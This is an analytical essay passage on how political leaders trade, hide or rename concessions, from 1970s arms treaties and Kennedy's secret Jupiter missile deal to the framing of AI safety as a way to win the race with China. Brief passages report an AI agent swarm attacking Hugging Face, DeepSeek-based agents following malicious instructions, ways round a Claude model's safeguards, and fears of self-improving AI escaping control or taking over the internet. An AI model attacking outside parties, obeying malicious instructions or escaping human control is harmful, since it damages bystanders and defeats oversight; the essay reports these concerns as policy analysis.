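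Few voters were following this. In a Pew survey that December, a majority supported the treaty, but 52% of respondents had heard only a little about it and 31% had heard nothing. Obama's difficulty was in the Senate, and more speeches to the public would probably not have helped much.

Michael McFaul, who watched the bargaining while working on Russia policy in Obama's White House, told Kreps that senators would have trusted Bush to have made the best deal available, but did not trust Obama to have done so. This fits the credibility argument, but other things had also changed since Bush's treaty. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, the new inspection rules gave senators more to question, and Republicans had an obvious motive to deny Obama a success before and after the midterms.

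Kreps and her colleagues accept that their model cannot distinguish this kind of partisanship from sincere hawkishness. The distinction matters a great deal for what a president says. Senators who doubt the president's judgement may listen to a better explanation, or to someone they trust, but those who want the president to fail will not. The president has to win without their votes or offer them something in return for their support.

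It is also unclear how much of the $85 billion was a side payment for ratification. Obama agreed that the arsenal needed modernising but said that the sum was more than he would have preferred, so only the excess counts as a side payment.

### Does the payment cancel the restraint?

If a president wins support for a weapons limit by approving other weapons, the country may end up with as many as before. Miller thought something like this had happened in the 1970s, which was supposed to be the decade of arms limitation. Between 1971 and 1980, the number of deployed American warheads doubled and the Soviet number tripled. He described domestic politics as a main reason arms control had disappointed its supporters. The military could weaken a proposal before negotiations began, and critics inside the government could then demand concessions in return for supporting whatever was left.

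Miller's best example is a ban on missiles with several warheads, which would have prevented much of the later growth in warheads had it been part of SALT I. Miller argues that Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue one partly because the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed it, and winning them over seemed to demand too much. Kissinger blamed the Soviets for preventing a serious discussion. On Miller's account, the military got its way before the Senate saw a treaty, which helps to explain why the Joint Chiefs then supported ratification.

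How much restraint survives depends on what would have happened without the treaty. Measured in money,

net restraint = *k* − (*s* − *s*₀),

where *k* is what the treaty saves, *s* is what the president promises to spend in return, and *s*₀ is what the government would have spent on those programmes anyway. For Nixon *s* and *s*₀ were close, so his promises took little away from the agreement. If the treaty had passed, Carter would have paid roughly the difference between 3% and 4% growth in the defence budget each year, less any increase that the crises of 1979 would have brought in any case.

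A budget comparison leaves out some of a treaty's value. Nixon's limit on missile defences closed off an expensive competition between defences and the missiles designed to get past them, and Miller counted it as a real success. New START brought inspectors back to Russian bases and capped the number of deployed warheads, while most of Obama's money was meant to maintain existing weapons and laboratories. The spending left those limits in place but worked against the goal he had announced in Prague.

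Kreps and colleagues suggest that voters are more likely to hear about an arms control treaty than about the weapons promised in exchange for it. A Democratic president can then keep a reputation for cutting arms while increasing military spending, so the next Democrat will face the same suspicion and have to make concessions again. The safeguards that Kennedy accepted in 1963 may have had a similar effect, since far more people remember the test ban treaty than the promise of vigorous underground testing.

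### Seeking an advantage, or expecting to be cheated

Some people reject the premise that an agreement should deliver restraint. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims that governments have pursued: getting rid of weapons, making a surprise attack less tempting, and gaining an advantage over a dangerous rival. A country can gain an advantage by getting stricter limits on its rival, as the United States and Britain did in the 1920s when they held Japan to six-tenths of their own naval strength. It can also agree to equal limits on a weapon that the rival is better at building. The reasoning is that an advantage can also prevent war, provided the country that gains it is the one less likely to start a war.

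A hawk can easily defend an agreement meant to keep a rival behind, because the rival is supposed to make the concession. Maurer also finds that successful agreements have usually served several aims at once, so a president can give different senators different reasons to support the same text. But the rival's leaders also hear what the president says, and a boast that the treaty will keep their country behind gives them a reason to refuse it, or to sign and cheat, as Germany and Japan did between the wars.

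Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, goes further and argues that most American agreements have been a mistake. Her paper comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a research group near Washington that is sceptical of arms control. In her account, the United States keeps to the letter and even the spirit of its treaties, while its adversaries ignore terms that become inconvenient. American restraint on nuclear testing and modernisation after the Cold War did not stop China or Russia from building up. She wants a designated government team to challenge the assumptions behind any new negotiation.

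Dodge's argument is strongest on compliance. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after promising to give it up, and she points out that Russia violated New START before suspending it. These violations give senators a legitimate reason to demand inspection or a reserve of strength before they vote for a treaty.

She is less convincing when she says American restraint never brings restraint in return. Gorbachev answered Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons within eight days in 1991, and the Soviets destroyed more missiles than the Americans under the INF treaty. Her account of the 1970s, in which Moscow expanded while Washington held back on missile defence, also leaves out Miller's emphasis that the American arsenal was growing too, and that the American lead in deliverable warheads was larger in absolute terms at the end of the decade than at the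 beginning.

The possibility of cheating also affects what a president should offer in exchange for votes, because a weapons programme promised to win ratification can outlast the treaty. New START has expired, for example, but the modernisation Obama promised to get it ratified is still under way.

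## Hiding the concession: the Jupiter missiles and renamed retreats

Kennedy, Carter and Obama had to bargain over their treaties because these needed Senate approval. A leader can make a promise to a rival in secret if it needs no vote. In October 1962 Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by promising the Soviet Union that he would remove American nuclear missiles from Turkey. He told almost nobody in his government, and officials publicly credited American firmness alone.

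A leader who does this is betting that the secret will keep. Suppose an open concession would cost the leader *c* in public support, and that exposure of a secret one would cost *c* plus a further *d* for the deception. If *q* is the chance of exposure while the leader is in office, secrecy is the cheaper choice on average when

*q* < *c* / (*c* + *d*).

If a concession alone would lose a leader ten points of approval, and being caught hiding it another fifteen, secrecy loses less approval on average than announcing the concession as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%. A leader can reduce that chance by telling few people and writing nothing down, but the rival also knows about the concession and can reveal it at any time.

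### A message on a Saturday night

The United States had fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey and thirty in Italy. On Friday 26 October, with American ships blockading Cuba, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a private letter implying that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles there if the United States promised not to invade the island. The next morning he publicly asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey as well. The same day, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed the pilot.

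Kennedy answered with a formal letter that accepted Friday's terms and left out Turkey. His brother Robert, the attorney general, discussed Turkey privately that evening with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who described the talk in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). When Dobrynin asked about the Jupiters, Robert Kennedy replied that if they were the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. Arranging their removal within NATO would take four or five months. But "the president can't say anything public in this regard about Turkey", he said, because a unilateral announcement would tear the alliance apart.

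Robert Kennedy gave a more personal reason for secrecy on 30 October. Khrushchev had put the understanding into a letter, and Kennedy insisted that Dobrynin take it back. According to the *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy said that such a letter might surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career". He confirmed the promise orally, and Dobrynin assured him that Moscow regarded it as strictly secret.

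Nine Americans knew of the promise, Burr and Nuti report in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. They were the two Kennedys, McNamara, Sorensen, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, and three senior officials from the State and Defense Departments. Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not among them. In an account included in a National Security Archive collection, Bundy explains that they feared the damage from a public bargain at Turkey's expense, and knew that even some of the president's closest advisers might see a private assurance as the betrayal of an ally. Robert Kennedy was to tell Dobrynin that any Soviet mention of the assurance would cancel it.

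The promise to remove the Jupiters was a real concession because it gave Khrushchev a commitment and a date, though it was a small one in military terms. Rusk later maintained that the missiles were coming out in any event. Officials had certainly wanted to be rid of them, and Rusk had raised the subject with Turkey's foreign minister in April 1961. But Kennedy then decided to go ahead with the deployment, and builders finished the Turkish sites only in December 1962, as Nash (1997) recounts in *The Other Missiles of October*. In October 1962, the US government wanted to remove the missiles but had no agreement with Turkey to do it. Khrushchev called the concession symbolic in his memoirs because the missiles were already obsolete.

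### Denials and a better missile

In January 1963 Bourke Hickenlooper, a Republican senator, asked Rusk to confirm that the removal of the Jupiter missiles was "in no way, shape or form, directly or indirectly" connected with the settlement over Cuba. "That is correct, sir," Rusk answered, according to the U.S. Senate transcript *Briefing on Cuban Developments* (1963). McNamara told a House subcommittee that there was no secret agreement. He said that Khrushchev had faced the full military power of the United States, and that this was "the reason, and the only reason" he withdrew, as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *U.S. Was Ready To Invade Cuba* (1963).

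Bundy later wrote that he and his colleagues had denied a deal in every forum, and that what they said was usually true in the narrowest sense. That defence is hard to apply to Rusk's answer because, by his own later account, Rusk had suggested telling the Russians about the Jupiters so that the issue would not complicate a settlement over Cuba.

The administration could hide the bargain but not the removal, since Italy and Turkey had to agree to it. So officials presented it as modernisation, with Polaris missiles on submarines in the Mediterranean taking over the Jupiters' targets. In January a steering group decided to say "replace" and avoid the word "withdrawal". It also kept the 1 April deadline out of messages to the two allies. In Italy the Americans added a newer short-range missile to the package, which made the claim of a general modernisation more credible.

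The explanation worked well because much of it was true. The Joint Chiefs calculated that Polaris was 27% more reliable and 25% more accurate than the Jupiter, and far more likely to survive an attack. But the Turkish military still wanted to keep its Jupiters. To win its consent, Washington reversed planned cuts in military aid and promised earlier deliveries of fighter-bombers, which delayed Taiwan's deliveries by six months. Kennedy was again compensating allies who did not know what the compensation was for. Nash describes senior air force officers as irked by both the extra aid and the loss of the missiles.

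The air force began taking the missiles down in Italy on 1 April and in Turkey on 15 April. The State Department managed the publicity carefully (Burr and Nuti, 2023, part 2). It told its embassies that neither the United States nor the host governments should help journalists photograph the work. But they shouldn't stop anyone from photographing the trucks, because too much mystery would attract attention. A Polaris submarine arrived at the port of Izmir the day before work started in Turkey. McNamara told Kennedy in a handwritten note on 25 April that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday".

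Some people guessed that there had been a trade. Amintore Fanfani, the Italian prime minister, asked about it in Washington, and Kennedy and McNamara both denied it. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, found that almost everyone he met in Rome suspected a trade. In the Senate, Barry Goldwater asked whether the removal was part of a deal over Cuba. Most American newspapers nevertheless accepted the story that the missiles were being replaced, and the subject soon left the news.

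The cover story created one awkward moment. Senator George Aiken asked Rusk why the United States, if it had decided to remove the missiles anyway, had not demanded something from Khrushchev in exchange, and whether it now looked soft. Kennedy had obtained a great deal, but Rusk could not say so, and replied that it would be very hard to trade this kind of modernisation for anything.

### "Adlai wanted a Munich"

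During the 1962 missile crisis, Adlai Stevenson, Kennedy's ambassador to the United Nations, took the lead in suggesting that the United States give up the Jupiters to get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Six weeks later, a mass-circulation magazine accused him of having wanted to appease Moscow.

Alsop and Bartlett (1962), two journalists close to Kennedy, told the story of the crisis from inside the White House in *In Time of Crisis*, an article for the Saturday Evening Post. They made famous Rusk's remark that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other fellow had just blinked. They called Khrushchev's request for the removal of the missiles in Turkey bad news, and concluded that he would retreat if America responded firmly where its vital interests were at stake. They also wrote that the White House had used "other means, which are still secret" to make Khrushchev's choice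 plain to him. Those means included the offer on Turkey as well as a threat, though readers would naturally have assumed only a threat.

The article quoted an unnamed official as saying that "Adlai wanted a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. The official said Stevenson had wanted to trade the Turkish, Italian and British missile bases for the Cuban ones. By September 1963 the American missiles had left all three countries, although the removal of those in Britain had been planned before the crisis.

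Stevenson made his proposal a week before Kennedy made his, when the United States had not yet put much pressure on Khrushchev, and a critic could argue that such an early offer would have invited further demands. Kennedy made his offer in secret, alongside a warning that the United States would remove the missiles in Cuba if the Soviets did not. But both proposals centered on the same exchange, which the article treated as shameful.

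Kennedy wrote to Stevenson on 5 December that he had not discussed the crisis with any newspapermen and was certain the quotations had not come from the White House. His press secretary issued a statement that praised Stevenson's work but did not deny the charge. Time's *The Stranger on the Squad* called the statement "brief" and "flabby". Decades later, the National Security Archive published letters between Stewart Alsop and his editor. According to the archive's announcement, reposted by Portside, the letters indicate that Kennedy himself was the official who had supplied the line about Munich.

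If that is right, the attack on Stevenson helped hide the trade. Readers who had just learned that the president's circle despised the idea of a trade were unlikely to suspect Kennedy of making one. Stevenson took the criticism that Kennedy might otherwise have faced, without knowing that Kennedy had made much the same offer.

### Twenty-seven years to an admission

Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, appeared in 1969, after his assassination, and revealed that he had discussed the Jupiters with Dobrynin. In the published version, he rejected any quid pro quo but said the missiles would be gone soon after the crisis. The political scientist Graham Allison concluded in 1971 that a bargain could hardly have been plainer. The historian Barton Bernstein established from declassified papers that Kennedy had made what *Cuban Missile Crisis* calls a "hedged promise". When a writer for Washington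 Monthly telephoned Charles Bartlett, who had co-written the Munich article, and told him about the promise, Bartlett did not believe it.

Bundy described the meeting of the nine in *Danger and Survival* (1988), though he still called the message a unilateral assurance. Sorensen made a fuller admission in January 1989, at a conference of former officials in Moscow. After Dobrynin complained that *Thirteen Days* did not make the deal clear, Sorensen confessed that he had edited the book. He said Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" about the Jupiters, but he had cut the passage because the deal was still secret. Dobrynin's own cable, released later, supported Sorensen's account.

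In the same 1988 book, Bundy wrote that by keeping the terms secret, he and the others had misled their colleagues, countrymen, successors and allies into believing that it had been enough to stand firm. Outside Kennedy's small group, only the Soviet leaders knew the terms.

### What the secrecy saved and what it cost

Americans voted in congressional elections on 6 November, ten days after Robert Kennedy saw Dobrynin. The Democrats gained seats in the Senate and lost only a few in the House, a good result for a president's party at midterm. President Kennedy's Gallup approval rating rose from 61% in October to 74% in November. Pollsters did not ask about an open missile trade, so nobody can say how much of this support he would have lost by making one. But Republicans had been attacking him over Cuba for months, and Nash judges that exposure of the secret trade would have been a political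 nightmare for the White House, if not a disaster.

Keeping the concession secret hurt Khrushchev. He could not reveal that the United States had agreed to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, so he appeared to have retreated for only a promise not to invade Cuba. When his colleagues removed him from power in 1964, his handling of Cuba was one of their complaints.

Kennedy and his brother also came to depend on Moscow's silence. By returning the letter, Robert Kennedy had told a foreign government which fact could ruin him. The threat to cancel the assurance gave Moscow a reason to stay silent, but only until the missiles were gone in April 1963. When Robert Kennedy ran for president in 1968, the Soviet government could have damaged his campaign by releasing its account, but it does not seem to have tried.

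The most serious charge against hiding the concession is that Americans learned the wrong lesson from the crisis. The CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War history, calls the crisis the most cited and most "mis-cited" analogy in later American policymaking, from the gradual escalation in Vietnam to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Alsop and Bartlett had reported Kennedy's caution that a showdown would not always make Khrushchev retreat, but the phrase "eyeball to eyeball" was much easier to remember.

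Ignorance of the missile trade cannot fully explain the decisions that took the United States into a large war in Vietnam. Johnson had not known about the trade, but Rusk, McNamara and Bundy had, and they were among his chief advisers as the war grew. The false account probably did more harm by shaping what the public, Congress and later officials expected of a strong president, because anyone who proposed a compromise would look weak compared with the Kennedy of the official story.

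For the same reason, the trade did nothing to build support for later agreements. Nash calls it the first agreement of the arms race under which both sides dismantled working nuclear delivery systems. If supporters of arms control had known about it, they could have cited it as evidence that a mutual reduction could make both countries safer. Kennedy understood the political risk of openly considering the Soviet side. In February 1963 he told the journalist Ben Bradlee that the 17,000 Soviet troops in Cuba looked different once one remembered the 27,000 American troops in Turkey. He then warned Bradlee not to repeat the remark, because "it isn't wise politically" to understand Khrushchev's problems in that way. Four months later, in his speech at American University, he asked Americans to show some of that understanding.

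Defenders of the secrecy answer that there might have been no settlement without it. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein argue in their study of the crisis that threats alone might have failed. Robert Kennedy's offer, and his frankness about the pressure on his brother, gave Khrushchev a positive reason to withdraw and made withdrawal less humiliating. A public trade would have angered Turkey and alarmed NATO in the middle of the crisis. Several of the officials involved have argued that a misleading account and some extra military aid were minor compared with a nuclear war.

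That justifies making the offer, but whether it had to be secret is less clear. Khrushchev had asked on Moscow radio that morning for an open trade. Rusk disclosed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a fallback in which the head of the United Nations would publicly propose the exchange. Kennedy may therefore have thought an open deal bearable, though nobody knows whether he would have used the plan. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that Khrushchev was prepared to withdraw before he read Dobrynin's report, so the secret offer may have made his decision easier without causing it.

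The defence also weakens with time. Silence may have helped to prevent a war in October 1962. But by 1969, when Sorensen cut the passage from the diary, the missiles had been gone for six years and Kennedy had been dead for more than five, so the secret was protecting reputations more than the peace.

### Calling it a saving: Trump and the exercises in South Korea

On 12 June 2018, after meeting the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un in Singapore, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would stop its "war games" with South Korea while talks went well. He said this would save "a tremendous amount of money" and called the exercises "very provocative". He announced the concession publicly and presented it as thrift and good sense.

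North Korea had demanded an end to the exercises for years and had itself called them "provocative." In 2017 China had proposed that the allies suspend them in exchange for a halt to North Korean weapons tests, and Washington had refused. North Korea had since stopped testing, so Trump could have presented the suspension as half of a fair exchange, but he mostly presented it as something the United States should want anyway.

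The suspension saved little money. The Pentagon estimated the following month that the main cancelled exercise, due in August, would have cost about $14 million, or about 0.002% of that year's American defence budget of roughly $700 billion. Trump may still have been sincere. He wrote in 2019 that he had objected to the cost of the drills long before he became president. Like Carter with the B-1, he may have felt that he was giving up nothing of value. But the American military had planned to hold the exercises and valued the practice, so the suspension was a concession by the definition used here, even if Trump did not see it as one.

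Members of Congress saw at once that suspending the exercises was a concession. John McCain, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called it a mistake and said it was unreciprocated. He accused Trump of parroting Chinese and North Korean propaganda by calling the exercises provocative. Joni Ernst, another Republican on the committee, asked why the country needed to suspend exercises that were legal. Democratic leaders complained that Trump had received only vague promises. That summer Congress restricted funding for cutting American forces in South Korea below 22,000, but it left decisions about the exercises to the president. A House committee had approved a version of the troop limit before the summit.

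The public was kinder to Trump. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken just after the summit, 51% of Americans approved of how he had handled North Korea, though only about a quarter expected the meeting to rid the peninsula of nuclear weapons. The question covered his whole policy, so the approval may partly reflect relief that the two leaders were talking after a year of threats. It does not show that people accepted the description of the exercises as a waste, or had thought about the exercises at all.

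Trump's suspension was public, so he did not need Kim to keep quiet about it, as Kennedy had needed Khrushchev to, and no archive could later expose it. But his opponents could dispute his description of it the same afternoon, while Kennedy's critics had to guess what he had promised.

Renaming a concession can also hide its bargaining value from people inside the government, who would still see that value if the concession were only kept secret. The nine officials in 1962 knew that the Jupiters were worth something to Khrushchev, and they used them to get something back. A leader who calls an exercise wasteful and provocative tells everyone, including the negotiators, that it has no bargaining value. Resuming it later then looks like spending money on a provocation. Aiken's question to Rusk in 1963 came from the same problem. Officials had called the removal of the missiles modernisation,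 so even a careful senator could not see that the country had received anything for them.

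## AI safety presented as a way to win

Trump called the end of the exercises in South Korea a saving. American officials and executives have gone further with AI safety, the work and rules intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, by claiming that it helps the United States win. If they are right, a president can make companies test their models before release without giving anything up, but if they are wrong, opponents can accuse the president of helping China by delaying American companies.

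The claim that AI safety is a way to win rests on four arguments: people adopt systems sooner when they trust them, safe products win export markets, good security stops rivals from taking American models, and a country that is well ahead has room to slow down and be careful. Only the last argument requires a leader to admit that safety slows development, so a leader who uses the other three can sound careful without asking any company to hold back.

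### Sullivan and the railways

President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. Its title listed American leadership first and safety last. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, introduced it that day in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. He said that making AI secure and trustworthy would help the country move faster, because "uncertainty breeds caution" and people are slower to use a system they doubt. He added that safety standards had let trains run faster in the early days of the railways.

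Sullivan made the best case for the adoption argument because he explained how testing saves time. Suppose that testing delays a model by three months, but an army medical service then approves it in nine months instead of eighteen. The service gets the model six months sooner. Testing speeds up a country's adoption of AI whenever it saves more time after release than it takes before.

The argument covers only the risks that customers notice and bear. A hospital will pay for a model that reads scans correctly, but it has little reason to pay for assurance that the model won't help a stranger make a pathogen. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the damage fell on an outsider rather than on OpenAI's customers. The need for customers' trust therefore gives companies a good reason to make AI reliable, but less reason to protect people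 who aren't customers.

Biden put most of the new duties on the government. For example, agencies could not take people out of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The US AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models, the most capable kind, before their release. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had been stricter. It required companies training the largest models to report on the training and on their safety tests, but it did not require them to delay a model. Congress gave railway companies less choice in 1893, when it made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory.

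Biden did make American companies forgo sales to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips that he introduced in October 2022. The controls stemmed from a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, would gain a permanent advantage.

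### "Safety" drops out of the name

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Three weeks later, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He also warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The United States did not sign the summit's declaration.

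In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had served as cover for censorship and regulation. Yet the office kept testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, still under voluntary agreements. In 1963 Kennedy's officials avoided the word "withdrawal" while withdrawing the Jupiter missiles. Similarly, CAISI's new name allowed safety testing to continue without anyone having to defend the word "safety".

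The administration published its AI Action Plan in July under the title *Winning the Race*, and its first line declared a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, the main proposals included removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws and speeding up government purchases of AI. The plan retained Sullivan's argument, naming distrust among the reasons that hospitals and other large organisations were slow to adopt AI. It also recommended research into the inner workings of models, since unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake, but none of this required developers to hold anything back.

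### What foreign customers buy

David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning the race meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and standards. Safety can help sell that technology. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

CAISI supplied the best evidence for the export argument in September 2025, when it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

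Many users did not seem to mind, as the same evaluation reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites figures from Fortune that put Chinese open-source models at 41% of downloads on Hugging Face last year, more than American ones. On one platform that tracks engineering work, Chinese models could handle about 75% of the tasks at roughly a fifth of the cost.

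Download counts don't measure sales, and American companies still earn most of the money. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and its rival Anthropic do. But the best American models are also more capable, so the revenue is poor evidence that customers are paying for safety. Abiri offers a more hopeful precedent, crediting environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. But BYD is Chinese, so although good rules may produce strong exporters, they do not determine which country those exporters come from.

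### Keeping models from rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its case to the Trump administration around security. In its March 2025 proposals for the Action Plan, it said that the country "must take decisive action to maintain technological leadership". Jones (2025) reports in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that the company asked for tighter controls on chip exports, stronger security at AI laboratories and government tests of models for national security risks. Jones notes that the testing rule would not have changed much for Anthropic. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July 2026 the company was warning that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

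The logic is stronger for preventing model theft than for restricting exports. A rival who steals a finished model gains years of work at once, however fast the original developer was moving. But guarding a model against theft doesn't stop it from misbehaving for its owner. Much of the cost also falls on other companies. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, loses Chinese customers because of export controls that Anthropic supports, while Anthropic gains some protection from Chinese competitors.

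In June 2026 the government used the security argument against Anthropic. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the company released Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model in the world, on a Tuesday and took it offline by Friday. The Commerce Department had sent a private letter restricting access by foreign nationals, including those in the United States. It apparently did so because Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had called the administration about ways to get around the model's safeguards. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that officials used export control law because the country had no AI safety law, and that the ban lasted a couple of weeks.

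The United States kept its strongest AI model off the market because officials thought it might be dangerous. This was restraint, and it came without a speech about winning. That same month, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether to submit their new models for government review.

### Amodei asks the industry to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had started to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network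 of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access, like an employee's, to check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

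Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He said it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He said he had opposed earlier calls for a pause because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of 2023, but that another year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Much of what the essay says about China is about keeping it behind in AI. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". According to Kumari, he accepted that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead allowed, or Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore wanted to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling, and prevent theft and distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs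 driven by commercial interests* quotes his prediction that these steps would widen the lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Amodei wanted the lead to be "as large as possible". Sullivan, of the Biden administration, had used almost the same words about chips in 2022.

Amodei set out a series of possible agreements with Beijing, from bans on particular dangerous uses to a broad limit on the pace of development, which he thought much harder to achieve. He wanted any deal to be either verifiable or so limited that cheating would bring no decisive military advantage. Kennedy had defended the test ban in 1963 on similar grounds. But The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a satellite can count missiles, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the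 same from outside as one where it is answering routine questions.

Amodei has also presented himself as a hawk. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". A hawkish reputation helped Nixon and Reagan, but Amodei's is less convincing because he gives up little by taking that position. The controls he wants would also hurt his Chinese competitors, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times. His call to slow American companies is more convincing, because Anthropic would have to slow down too.

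Critics complained that Amodei wanted the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if the controls slow China more than the safety work slows America. Bauschard (2026) raises a harder problem in *The Race to What?*, arguing that Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining which capabilities matter, how long an advantage would last, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Those answers also determine how much of its lead a country can safely give up.

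### How much slowing a lead can pay for

Let *L* be the American lead in months and *D* the months of progress that American developers give up by slowing down. If Chinese developers carried on at full speed, the remaining lead would be *L* − *D*. But they learn partly by following American models. If *f* is the fraction of the American delay that this passes on to them, the remaining lead is

*L* − (1 − *f*) × *D*.

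ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about 6 to 7 months behind the US. The table uses a US lead of 6.5 months and four made-up values of *f*. A negative number means China has moved ahead.

| Share of the delay passed on to China (*f*) | Lead after a 6-month delay | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −5.5 | −17.5 |
| One quarter | 2.0 | −2.5 | −11.5 |
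| One half | 3.5 | 0.5 | −5.5 |
| Three quarters | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. On these numbers, the United States could slow down for one year without falling behind if China slowed by about half as much, and for two years only if China slowed by nearly three quarters as much. Otherwise it would have to widen its lead first. That creates a timing problem for the essay, because Amodei expected the benefits of chip controls to come over three to five years but feared a disaster within one.

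Some evidence suggests that *f* is well above zero. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about sixteen times as much AI computing power as China, so a gap of only half a year suggests that following helps China a great deal. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated AI research would use up much of the lead but probably not all of it.

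Holding back finished models might not put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, since Chinese developers would have fewer new ones to copy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, made a similar suggestion in his reply to Amodei. Musk doubted that research would slow but said that companies could keep new capabilities from public release. But withholding releases would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the laboratories, which is the source of Amodei's worry about recursive self-improvement.

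Sacks had used almost the same estimate to argue the opposite. The country was only six to nine months ahead, he said, so "every month counts". His conclusion follows if an American delay would not slow China at all and if a brief Chinese lead would be disastrous. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and asks why anyone would give up permanent safeguards for so brief an advantage. This is a good objection to racing, but it also weakens Amodei's case, because a lead that disappears even if America doesn't slow down leaves little time for caution.

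Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* avoids most of this by arguing that safety rules have too small an effect to decide the race. It estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. The argument may be right for testing and reporting, but a deliberate delay of a year or more is a different policy, and its advocates cannot use the estimate to defend it.

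Having a lead is therefore a sound argument for short delays but an uncertain one for the long delays Amodei wanted. Eisenhower spoke in 1953 with a stockpile many times the size of his rival's, whereas Amodei had a lead of about six months.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, *The Indian Express* and others reported. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. These endorsements from competitors make it harder to dismiss the essay as a trick to slow them down, although they did not commit anyone to delaying the release of a model.

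Sacks, who had left his White House post, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic, an established company, was seeking rules that would hurt newcomers. He wrote that if an unreleased model was frightening enough, Anthropic should hold it back and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also argued that the company's motives could hardly be purely altruistic, because it faced huge legal liability if its products enabled a serious cyberattack.

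Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more sympathetic to regulation but also pointed out that Anthropic was currently winning the commercial race. The company in front gains most from a freeze. Sacks was right that Anthropic could slow down alone, but he did not answer Amodei's point that a single careful company would fall behind, and that without government help, agreeing on a common pace with competitors might be illegal.

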